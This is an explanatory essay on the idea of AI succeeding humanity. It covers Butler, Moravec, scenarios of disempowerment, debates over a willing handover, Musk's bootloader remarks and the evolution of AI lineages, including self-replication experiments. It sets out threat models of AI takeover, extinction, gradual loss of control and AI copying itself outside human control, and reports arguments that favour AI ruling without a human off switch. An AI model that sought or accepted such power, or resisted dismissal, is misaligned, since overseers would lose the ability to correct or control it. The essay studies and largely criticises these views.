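# AI as humanity's successor: human disempowerment and non-human futures

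## Where does the idea of AI as humanity's successor come from?

Philosophers, computer scientists and at least one novelist have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will one day replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth. Humanity's "successor" is any kind of being that takes that position, by any route, including machines that seize power, machines that people give power to, and descendants who are part human and part machine. The idea is much older than the computer. An English sheep farmer in New Zealand published a version of it in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

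In its simplest form, the argument starts with why humans dominate other animals. People are not especially strong or fast, yet they and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals, and the fate of many wild species depends on human decisions. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich attribute this dominance to intelligence, especially collective intelligence. They add that the human brain evolved with limits on its speed and memory, so it would be foolish to assume that nothing could surpass it. If people build a machine that does, it would have the advantage that humans now have over other animals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because human survival could come to depend on the goodwill of machines, much as the gorilla's survival now depends on humans.

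A very clever machine might be able to dominate people but leave them alone because it had no use for land or power. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in 2019. They said that natural selection gave humans their desire to dominate, and that AI has no such history. Anyone who predicts that machines will take over therefore needs to explain how that would happen.

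People who call AI humanity's successor tend to make three separate claims at once. They forecast that AI will take humanity's place, perhaps by some date, describe a mechanism by which this would happen, and judge whether it would be good or bad. Someone can accept the forecast and dread it, or think AI successors would be good without ever expecting to see one. Evidence for one claim also tends to be useless for assessing the others. For example, falling computer prices may help predict when intelligent machines will arrive, but not whether their arrival would be good.

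### Butler's letter

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer who later became known as a novelist. He got hold of Darwin's book soon after it came out and, according to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*, wrote an anonymous dialogue for and against its theory in late 1862 for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 the same paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

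Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, after the vegetable and animal kingdoms. He traced their descent from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, the giant steamship of the day. His main evidence was how quickly machines had developed while animals and plants had hardly changed. He wrote that people often debated what sort of creature would succeed man, and that they were building it themselves. In his view, people gave machines more power every day to regulate and run themselves, and this power would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. He set no date, but thought the outcome was only "a question of time".

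Butler says in his letter that usefulness to people has played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. His example is the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day make clocks extinct because people prefer watches. This process doesn't require machines to be hostile or to have any aims. People improve machines because it suits them, more and more people spend their working lives tending them, and they come to depend on them through choices that each looked sensible.

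Butler also offers some hope. He predicts that man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will probably live better tamed than wild. He expects machines to treat people kindly because they need people to feed them, mend them and bring their young into the world. Dependence may be weaker protection than he suggests, since it gives the stronger party a reason to keep the weaker one alive but not necessarily to treat it well. People depend on sheep but still eat them, though Butler notes that machines cannot eat people. He also sees that the dependence might end, since it lasts only until machines develop reproductive organs of their own. He remarks that machinery was already helping to make machinery, and that human interests pushed in that direction.

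The finance researchers Lo and Zhao (2026) open *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* with the sentence about kindness from Butler's letter. They then point out that he relied on machines needing humans, and that this need may weaken or vanish as AI systems get better at maintaining and copying themselves.

Butler promises his readers a comfortable servitude, but ends by calling for war to the death against every machine. If that is impossible, he says, the servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. He reworked the material into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that had destroyed most of its machines. Taken at face value, though, his ending means that being well looked after does not make up for losing supremacy.

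### Dates and mechanisms

A century and a quarter later, people who worked with computers began to put dates on the forecast. Hans Moravec, who directed a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988. Its opening line, which Kirkus Reviews quoted, predicts that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years.

Moravec based the date on raw computing power. In the *Preface* to a later book, Moravec (1998) recalled that in 1978 he thought humanlike performance needed about a million times more computer power than machines then had, and that a crash programme might get there in ten years. In 1988 he expected it on a $10,000 personal computer in forty years, or 2028. In 1998 he still expected it in forty years, which moved the date to 2038, but now on a $1,000 computer.

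The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin made a similar calculation in *Artificial Life* (1990), a paper published as a book chapter in 1991. They assumed that the brain has 10 billion neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, for a total of a trillion bits per second. Computing power had been growing about a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubling roughly every two years, and at that rate computers would match the brain by about 2025. The figure for the brain is a guess, but even if it is too low by a factor of a thousand, the date would be only twenty years later.

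The calculation covers only hardware. Farmer and Belin said that software was much harder to predict, because it might need a few broad breakthroughs or many small ones. Their overall forecast was therefore loose. They expected that within fifty to a hundred years there would be a new class of organisms, designed by people but reproducing and evolving by themselves.

Moravec's clearest wrong prediction was about household robots. He admitted in 1998 that the companies he had counted on had found no customers and folded. He had already given a good reason in *Mind Children* why robot bodies would be hard, which is that sensing and moving draw on a billion years of evolution, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top. As Brad Leithauser (1989) put it in *No Loyalty to DNA*, his New Yorker review of the book, it is easier to teach a robot expert chess than to teach it to move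 the pieces.

The two works differ on the mechanism. For Moravec, culture is what evolves, and he defines it as all the information people keep outside their genes, in their nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still needs human bodies to carry it on. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will no longer need those bodies and can pass from one generation of machines to the next. He calls this a "genetic takeover" and says that human DNA will then no longer be needed. Moravec is applying Butler's condition, that machines be able to reproduce, to machines built from silicon.

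Moravec's successors would also include some former humans. In a passage that Leithauser quotes, a robot surgeon works through the brain of a conscious patient layer by layer. It writes a program that imitates each layer and lets the patient press a button to compare the program with the tissue. Once the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon cuts the tissue away. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. Leithauser objected that Moravec assumes what is in dispute, that a mind is a kind of machine that other machinery can duplicate. He also doubted that a person who could not die would still be human, in which case the species might disappear if its members became immortal.

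Farmer and Belin emphasize how traits pass from one generation to the next. In Darwin's scheme, variation is random and offspring inherit only genes. The earlier naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. He was wrong about giraffes, but culture does work this way, because people pass on what they have learned, and culture has changed far faster than bodies. Artificial organisms would extend Lamarckian inheritance to the body itself. At first people would edit the designs for commercial ends, much as carmakers revise blueprints. Later, as the organisms grew more intelligent, they could edit their own designs.

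The paper argues that money drives all this and makes the outcome unavoidable. This is its weakest part. Demand for useful machines does not automatically create demand for machines that reproduce, and a firm that sells copies has every reason to control the copying itself. The paper's best example is a NASA study group's work on aluminium-mining machines for the Moon, which would build more of themselves from 100 tonnes of starting equipment. This is a special case, because shipping is so expensive there that self-reproduction is the whole point. The example from Earth is a computer virus that copied itself well enough to bring computers at many major universities to a standstill in 1988. But the paper concedes that viruses of that period evolved mainly when programmers rewrote them.

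Moravec was cheerful about the prospect of AI replacing humanity, which makes him an early advocate of what people now call successionism, the view that this would be good or at least acceptable. Farmer and Belin thought that artificial life could turn out to be either the ugliest disaster on Earth or humanity's most beautiful creation. They worried most about self-reproducing weapons, which people might be unable to dismantle even after agreeing to. They also wrote that humans may be "the first species to create its own successor", and that it would be shallow to shun the project without deeper thought. They argued this partly on the grounds that no species has lasted forever, which is true but doesn't tell us whether to welcome humanity's end.

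Boudry and Friederich make the more general criticism that many of the early predictions, and some recent ones, picture evolution as a climb towards greater perfection, with machines as the next rung. Natural selection has no such direction. Butler's procession of kingdoms and Farmer and Belin's talk of an "inexorable" tendency in nature towards order are both open to this criticism. Their more specific claims are not, because they concern who copies the machines, changes their designs and keeps them running. Whether those claims apply to present-day AI depends on how it is made.

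### How companies make, copy and withdraw AI models

A current AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In the first stage of training, a program repeatedly feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right word more likely. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or solutions that a computer can check. They choose the data and the rewards and test the result, but they do not write the model's behaviour line by line.

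A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. To deploy it, a company loads copies of the file onto chips in data centres, and each running copy is called an instance. The copies are exact and cheap to make, but the chips and electricity are expensive. The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so a conversation doesn't change them unless developers include a record of it in later training.

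New models inherit from old ones in several ways. Developers may continue training from existing weights, start afresh with much the same code and data, or train a new model on an older one's output, which is called distillation. Lo and Zhao describe AI as replicating through deployment and distillation, and varying through training. They also stress that instances with the same weights and infrastructure can fail together.

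Retiring an AI model is less final than death, because the company that stops running it can keep the weights and load them again years later. If a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, no company can withdraw every copy.

In late 2026 the strongest AI systems can program and do mathematics for long stretches with little supervision. Lo and Zhao note that in September OpenAI had roughly 10,000 AI agents working at the same time on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But by Moravec's own test the takeover has not happened, because people still build and run the power stations, make the chips, replace broken parts and do much of the work of restoring systems after a failure.

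Modern versions of the argument use a few technical terms. Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some variants leave more copies or offspring than others and pass on their traits. When a patient takes an antibiotic, the bacteria that tolerate it survive and multiply, and soon make up most of the population. Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies or offspring in a given environment, not its strength or merit. A dandelion that flowers close to the ground has high fitness on a mown lawn but may have low fitness in a tall meadow.

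An AI lineage is a line of systems in which later ones inherit traits such as weights, code or a training recipe from earlier ones. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts as people intend and in their interest. A customer-service program told to reduce complaints is badly aligned if it does so by hiding the complaints form.

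## How does losing power differ from a future that is not human?

Butler and Moravec both expected machines to take humanity's place. In Butler's future, machines tame people, who lose their power but keep their bodies. Moravec instead describes a surgical patient who gives up his body without anyone taking power from him.

Disempowerment means that people survive but lose, perhaps permanently, the ability to control their own affairs. A non-human outcome is a future whose dominant beings are not biological humans, whether or not people lost power against their will. Writers often treat the two as the same because an AI takeover would bring both, but each can happen without the other.

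Suppose a president uses AI to run the police, the army and the tax office, and so no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers or officials. Almost all of the world's eight billion people have lost power and may never get it back, even though the dominant being on Earth is a biological human and, in that sense, humanity still rules.

Suppose that over three hundred years most people choose to enhance their brains or move into computers, one at a time and under laws they voted for. Biological humans end up as a small minority with full civil rights. They are no longer the dominant beings, but nobody has taken power from anybody.

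### Three senses of "human"

People who disagree about whether that last future is human may only be using the word differently. "Human" can mean the biological species. It can also mean descent from the species, which includes enhanced people and uploads (minds copied from a brain into a computer). Or it can mean carrying on human values, such as love, curiosity and fairness, in any kind of body.

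A being can be human by species, descent or values. An uploaded grandmother is outside the species but descends from it, and if she still loves her grandchildren, she shares its values too. A kind and curious AI that wasn't copied from a brain is human only in its values. A population of *Homo sapiens* that had learned to love cruelty would be human by species and descent, but would have abandoned most of what people now care about. The term "non-human outcome" uses the species sense because it is the easiest to check, so it includes the peaceful uploading future even if everyone in it would call themselves human.

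Descent is hard to define. Moravec counted robots as the children of human minds because they would carry on human culture, and today's models learn from an enormous store of human writing. If learning from people counts as descent, every AI model qualifies and the word excludes almost nothing. It is more useful to ask whether a particular person has become the new being. The answer depends on whether other machinery can duplicate a mind, which Leithauser doubted. If it can't, uploading kills the person and replaces them, even if they chose it.

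Enhancement has no sharp boundary either. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that people could use AI to become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". Someone with an AI assistant is plainly human in all three senses, but it is harder to classify someone whose implant does most of the thinking.

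If a human future is one that keeps human values, the next question is which values it should keep. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, warns against AIs that lock in the moral beliefs of twenty-first-century people. It argues that if people do hand power to AIs, it should go to AIs that reflect on ethics and act on their conclusions, even where these depart from current practice. On this view, the human value most worth keeping is the habit of revising the others. But the more freely the AIs revise those values, the less it means to call the result human. An AI could keep the habit of careful reflection and still decide that cruelty was fine.

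### Eight scenarios

The table takes each scenario in its purest form. A real history could start in one row and end in another.

| Scenario | Do people survive? | Do they govern themselves? | Did they consent? | Could they reverse it? | Dominant beings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent AI rule by force | Yes | No | No | No | AI |
| Extinction by AI | No | No | No | No | AI |
| Human dictatorship backed by AI | Yes | Only the ruler's circle | No | Only the ruler could, easily | A few biological humans |
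| Voluntary uploading or enhancement over generations | Those who decline, at least at first | Yes | Yes, person by person | Partly, while biological people remain | Uploads and enhanced people |
| AI settles space while people govern Earth | Yes | Yes, on Earth | Perhaps | On Earth only | AI in space, humans on Earth |
| Willing handover to AI | Yes | No | The generation that chose it | Only if the AI allows it | AI |
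| Gradual loss of influence | Yes, at least at first | Less and less | To single steps, never to the whole | Early on | AI systems and the organisations that run on them |
| Merger of people and machines | In altered form | Jointly with the machines, or not at all | Depends on the pressure to join | Less with each step | Human-machine combinations |

A dictatorship can disempower people without making the future non-human. Uploading human minds and settling space are non-human outcomes that need not disempower anyone. Extinction is a form of replacement, in which AI systems take humanity's place and biological humans cease to exist. It is not disempowerment as defined here, because no humans survive to be disempowered.

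Some of the scores are debatable. If AI holds the rest of the solar system, people may govern Earth only because the AI has no use for it, and in that case they are only partly self-governing. Merger is the vaguest row. It could mean a partnership or an arrangement in which people supply the body and the AI makes the decisions, and biology has examples of both.

### A handover that binds later generations

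In *Handing over humanity* (November 2026), the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo describes people who expect a willing handover, an idea that used to seem hypothetical. One of them, a developer at a big AI lab, told her that once superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrived, people would live permanently under an AI that was, with luck, benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he could see no other, and he thought it was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

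Teslo found that such talk was not unusual in the city, and that many people there see handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Her evidence is personal, and one unnamed developer is not enough to show how common the view is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, credits her with estimating that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with more support inside the companies, though such an estimate is much weaker evidence than a poll.

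The leaders of the companies say the opposite in public. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports handover. Williams doubts this denial because of Amodei's earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less suspicious, and argues in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan.

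In his lecture, Ball said that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society, and that people hold it because they think it inevitable, without agreeing that it is good. He despises this consensus. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the published version of the lecture, presents this as his own opinion rather than OpenAI's. Teslo's developer seems to share the consensus. He forecasts handover and ranks it above extinction, but that doesn't mean he wants it.

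Others do make a positive case. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who has written about several versions of handover and, as she reads him, favours one he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and arrange the world as it saw fit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five visions of handover: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and, again, "God". Judging by the names, they differ a good deal in how easily people could reverse the handover, since voters can, for example, remove a president.

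Even if every adult alive voted for the "God" version after years of honest debate, their grandchildren would have had no vote. A defender can reply that every generation binds the next by drawing borders, burning coal and raising children in a religion, but later generations can redraw a border or leave a religion. Few people would accept a constitution that its citizens could never amend, however large the majority that first passed it.

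Refusing to build superintelligence also binds later generations. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker in which Alexander says a permanent ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". If a ban led to extinction, it could be as final as handing power to AI. If it only held civilization back, it would be less final, because a later parliament could repeal the ban but couldn't remove a superintelligence from power.

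Voters would also be under pressure, because most of them, like Teslo's developer, would prefer AI rule to death. Pressure alone doesn't invalidate consent, since a patient with gangrene can validly agree to an amputation. But the surgeon didn't cause the gangrene, whereas the companies that would carry out the handover are also building the technology that makes the alternative so frightening. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) complains that they are doing so without the public's consent.

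### Comfort and drift

Butler thought that people would live better tamed than wild, and he may have been right that they would be better fed. But a servant is treated well only as long as the master stays kind, and an owner who never beats his slaves still owns them. A benevolent AI might be far more reliable than any human owner, but Teslo asks how anyone could establish that beforehand, and people who got it wrong would have no remedy.

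It would make a great difference if the AI stepped down whenever people asked it to, because it would then be closer to a very powerful civil servant. But people would have to be able to use the right to dismiss it in practice. After AI had run the hospitals and power stations for two generations, they might be unable to dismiss it safely because they no longer knew how to run these themselves.

OpenAI's proposed limits on the gap between people and superintelligence would help keep such a right usable. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor and control other AI, and by keeping well-aligned systems ahead of badly aligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require capping the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

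Humans can also lose power without any handover, through ordinary decisions by firms, governments and families that each find AI does a job better. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to the machines because those that do so succeed.

A slow change becomes disempowerment when the people who dislike it can no longer do anything about it, and they may not find this out until they try. The lack of a vote doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong, since nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution or the spread of English. But it would be odd to say that a farmer who buys a tractor has agreed to the emptying of the villages. Industrialisation was tolerable, where it was, because people who came to hate its effects could still pass factory laws and form unions.

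### Does consent, reversibility or composition matter most?

Comparing pairs of rows in the table helps to separate these tests. A willing handover and AI rule by force differ mainly in consent. The handover seems less bad because nobody was conquered. But consent does little for anyone except the people who gave it, since someone born a century later would live under the same ruler and have no say in either case.

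A human dictatorship and AI rule by force differ in composition, meaning the kind of being in charge, but where power is concerned, this matters much less than whether anyone can remove the ruler. If an AI replaced a dictator and gave the same orders, his subjects might not notice. Human dictators eventually die, which has often been their subjects' best hope, but an AI-run police force might stay loyal to the next one.

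How bad a loss of power is therefore seems to depend mostly on whether it can be reversed. If each generation could take back control and chose not to, it would be giving its own consent, which would largely solve the problem of the grandchildren. People could also correct their mistake if they turned out to be wrong about the AI. Reversibility isn't always good, though. Nobody wants the abolition of slavery to be easier to undo, and a supporter of the "God" version could argue that if a benevolent ruler has an off switch, the next demagogue could use it. That argument is only as strong as the evidence that the ruler is benevolent, so the less certain people are of this, the more they should want the switch.

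Whether the future is human matters in a different way from who holds power. If everyone alive freely decided to have no children and leave the planet to AI, no later human generation would exist to complain. Many people would still think that something terrible had happened, and their objection could only be to what is left. Whether they are right depends partly on whether the AI successors' lives have value, which we can't settle by asking whether humans consented or could reverse the decision.

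### Musk's bootloader

A dispute in October 2026 shows how easily people confuse losing power with a future that is not human. It concerned Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, and his metaphor of humans as a bootloader for superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts and prepares it for the main software. Ginevra Davis traces the metaphor's history in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. In 2014 Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in April 2025 he wrote that it increasingly looked as if they were. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

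Many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had revealed his true views. Ball took Musk to mean that people were building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder account, in which Musk had recast an old warning as a possible success but was still concerned about safety.

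The post doesn't mention what happens to people afterwards, and the bootloader metaphor leaves it open. Davis had pointed out in March that a computer doesn't necessarily delete the bootloader once the main program is running; the bootloader just stops being active. An inactive bootloader could stand for a species that has died out or one that has comfortably retired, but it is hard to read it as a species that still governs itself.

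In July, Musk insisted that in ten years humans would no longer be in charge of the world (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*). In October, he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that people could not realistically keep final control over machines so much smarter than themselves, and that superintelligence would treat them much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. Huxiu published a Chinese translation of that interview, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026).

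On a podcast released on 1 December, which Huxiu also translated, an interviewer asked Musk whether the bootloader idea was a tragedy or a law of nature. He answered that machine intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that people should not step aside. His favourite future was the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where very powerful AIs look after people and help them flourish. He also retold how he broke with Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a speciesist for insisting that the future must include humans.

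Musk expects human disempowerment and a non-human future, but says he opposes replacing humanity. Critics who saw a call for human extinction in his post read more into it than it contained, although his clearest denial came only after two months of criticism. Those who worried about humans losing power had good reason to. One of his arguments for keeping people is also rather weak. He says that nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are, while humans are hardy, so humanity should remain as a safety backstop. Like the usefulness that Butler thought would protect people from machines, that reason holds only until machines no longer need people.

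In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the blogger Jack Despain Zhou reacts the same way to Musk's post and Alexander's "God" proposal, and groups them among signs of a shrinking human role. Both do show humans with a smaller role, but Alexander's proposal concerns how a godlike AI should govern the human world, while Musk's post has no people in it after the launch.

### Does "successionism" hide a wider wish?

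The philosopher Émile Torres thinks critics are wrong to attack only successionism, the view that welcomes AI as humanity's heir. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the term hides a more widespread hope in Silicon Valley for a future that belongs to transformed humans. People with this hope want to build aligned superintelligence so that they can merge with it or upload themselves. Many of them strongly object to being displaced by new and unrelated AIs, which Torres compares to an invasive species on an island.

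Torres then separates two views about the humans who remain. On the coexistence view, biological people live alongside posthumans, Torres's word for both kinds of successor, while on the replacement view posthumans replace them. Either view can be combined with either kind of successor, so a person might want uploads to live beside ordinary people or to replace them.

This correction is useful because a debate about AI successors alone would miss a future in which nobody is biologically human and everyone claims human ancestry. But Torres also calls the whole movement pro-extinctionist, citing Altman and Amodei among the examples. Altman has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and has signed up with a company to have his brain digitised after death. Amodei has written that medicine might greatly lengthen life and that digital minds might one day help humanity transcend its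 physical limits. In the passages Torres cites, neither man says that biological humans should disappear. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so publicly, and relies instead on a prediction that once posthumans ran the world, biological humans would soon die out because they would serve no purpose and still use up resources.

Supporters of coexistence say that a person can want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace anybody. Torres finds this totally implausible, but there are reasons to take it seriously. People spend a great deal on pensioners and nature reserves without asking for a return. Posthumans who had once been ordinary people might feel the same about their brothers and sisters who remained human. And if humans went extinct anyway, people who had hoped for coexistence would have made a terrible mistake, but they would not have wanted that outcome.

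Torres's prediction could still come true. People have endangered gorillas mostly because they wanted the forests gorillas live in, without any ill will towards the animals. Coexistence would require posthumans to maintain their goodwill for as long as biological people were at their mercy, perhaps for thousands of years. That is a strong reason to ask supporters of coexistence what would protect the people who declined to change.

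Teslo has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, though she doesn't think this view is common.

### What to ask of a succession claim

A claim that AI will or should succeed humanity is hard to assess until its author has answered some questions:

- Is this a forecast, a recommendation, or a choice of the least bad option?
- Who are the dominant beings, and are they human by species, by descent, by values or not at all?
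- Do biological people survive, and whose goodwill does their survival depend on?
- Can people overrule the dominant beings, or only ask them for things?
- Who agreed to the change, and what would have happened to them if they had refused?
- Could their grandchildren undo it with the skills and machinery they would actually have?

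## Do AI systems reproduce, vary and compete as living things do?

Butler, and later Farmer and Belin, expected machines to succeed humans by evolving. Whether they literally could depends on what evolution requires. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals in a population must differ (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in those differences (heredity). A population of identical clones therefore can't evolve this way, nor can one whose members survive and reproduce purely by luck.

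In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development will meet all three conditions. He expects plenty of variation, because armies and advertisers will adapt AI to their different needs. Heredity, which he calls retention, can occur without anything like birth when developers base new models on old ones, even if they reuse only the code and data.

Some systems are fitter than others because people use, copy and imitate them more. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's traits spread into a rival's product.

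Hendrycks seems to be right on all three counts. To show that nothing here depends on biology, he cites the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *W*

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, *W* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is how much the successors differ from it in the trait. Cov means covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E means the average. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes between parent and successor.

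Suppose a company runs equal numbers of a terse chatbot (*z* = 0) and a chatty one (*z* = 1). Customers prefer the chatty one, so each chatty copy leaves two successors and each terse copy leaves one. Average chattiness rises from 0.5 to 0.67, entirely through the first term. But if engineers tone the chatty successors down to 0.75, the average stays at 0.5, because the second term, which measures the effect of their edits, cancels the strong selection measured by the first. The equation holds in both cases, so it can't predict which will happen.

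### How Darwinian is AI development?

Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variation comes from, or who or what selects the surviving variants. Many harmless things meet them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) gives the example of bus timetables, which planners often improve by generating variants and keeping the best, although the timetables do not copy themselves.

Dogs also meet the conditions for evolution by selection. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural selection and deliberate breeding because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich accept this as a point about definitions but think ignoring the difference is a mistake when forecasting. Wolves and spaniels both descend from animals that out-reproduced others, but that fact alone doesn't show which is safer around small children. Likewise, showing that AI systems undergo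 selection wouldn't settle whether it would make them selfish.

Boudry and Friederich therefore ask to what extent AI development is Darwinian, using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. In the clearest cases, small variations build up over many generations of accurate but imperfect copying. Marginal cases include empires, some of which grow faster than others without clearly reproducing.

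One dimension is copying fidelity. Too many errors destroy good variants, but perfect copying creates no new ones. In animals and plants, cells introduce at most about one mutation for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy. Most computer viruses copy themselves perfectly, so Boudry and Friederich count them as marginal cases. Copies of AI weights are normally perfect too.

Evolution in the wild mostly proceeds by small changes, while engineers can replace a whole design at once. AI developers also borrow constantly from one another, which mixes lineages, and Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection. This argument seems to me the weaker part of their case, since bacteria also pass genes between lineages and still evolve very effectively.

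The most important dimension is foresight. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and companies choose which models to release. Boudry and Friederich think foresight in choosing matters more, because whoever chooses with a purpose determines what spreads, even if the variation is random. The chooser doesn't need to understand the underlying mechanism either. Dog breeders produced the dogs they wanted for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

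| | How exact is copying? | How large are the changes? | Do traits cross between lineages? | Who directs the variation? | Who decides what gets copied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | Very, with rare errors | Mostly small | Often | Nobody | Nobody |
| Dog breeds | Very, but mating reshuffles the genes | Mostly small | When breeders cross them | Nobody, beyond the choice of mates | Breeders |
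| Computer viruses | Usually perfect | None until a rewrite, which may be large | When programmers reuse code | Mostly programmers | Nobody after release, though defenders delete what they find |
| AI model families | Perfect for a file, loose from one model to the next | Often large | Constantly | Engineers, with partial understanding | Companies, users and regulators |

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly meet this test, since most choose their own mates. Similarly, AI is domesticated if people control its copying and survival, and feral if it copies itself and competes outside human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, make nearly the same distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios in their 2026 paper on evolvable AI.

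Müller and colleagues are less sure than Boudry and Friederich which side of this distinction AI falls on. Once a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of hobbyists and competitors can modify and copy them, which Müller and colleagues think looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is still breeding, even when many people do it. Medieval crops came from countless separate choices by farmers, with no central programme.

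Boudry is right that this isn't blind selection, but each farmer chose only which seeds to keep, not what the crop would become over five centuries. Darwin called this unconscious selection and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. AI could develop in the same way, without anyone controlling the overall result, even if sensible people make every choice.

### What would the replicator be?

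A replicator is whatever gets copied and persists through its copies. In biology it is usually the gene, because an individual animal dies and sexual reproduction breaks up its combination of genes. AI has several candidates, and what counts as a generation depends on which one is chosen.

If the replicator is a model's file of weights, a generation can be as short as the time it takes to copy the file. But Hintze points out that a model spreading only by exact copies can't evolve, because every copy is the same. Copies vary when someone trains them further, and then a generation lasts as long as that training.

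If the thing that reproduces is the training recipe (the code, data and methods that produce a model), each full training run is a generation. The new model may start from random weights and inherit nothing from the old model's file. Many AI agents also have a harness, an outer program that gives the model its tools and instructions, and someone can create a new generation of the harness by editing it for a few minutes. A prompt can pass to a new generation whenever someone pastes it into another conversation, and a persona, a recurring character that a model adopts, might spread in a similar way.

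Hendrycks writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. That pace is plausible for copying a model's files, but copying alone creates no new variation for selection to act on. Full training runs create plenty of variation, but they are slow and expensive. Prompts and harnesses (the software built around a model) can be varied quickly, though what they can achieve depends on the underlying model.

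Hintze tested several of these possibilities, beginning with tiny language models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, where large models have billions. Each model output a program for training its successor, and mistakes in copying the program served as mutations. He then let 100 deliberately poor replicators compete for a fixed amount of computing. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies of their parent rose from 5.5% to 92%.

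In an earlier run, Hintze made selection favour replication that was fast and used few resources, without counting whether the offspring could reproduce. A mutant that barely trained its successor took over, its offspring were sterile, and the population died out in the eighteenth generation.

Random changes to the weights worked poorly. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and selected them for skill at a simple game of catching falling blocks. The surviving models' average score rose from 50% to only about 57–60% and then stalled. At the highest rate, most populations died out because mutations broke the instructions for copying. Twelve other populations lost the instruction that caused mutations and became perfect copiers.

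The result from these twelve populations is perhaps the most interesting in the paper. Most mutations do harm, so selection favours accurate copying. Organisms can never copy themselves entirely without error, but software can, and it then stops evolving. A population of AI systems might therefore start to evolve and then stop, because selection had eliminated its copying errors.

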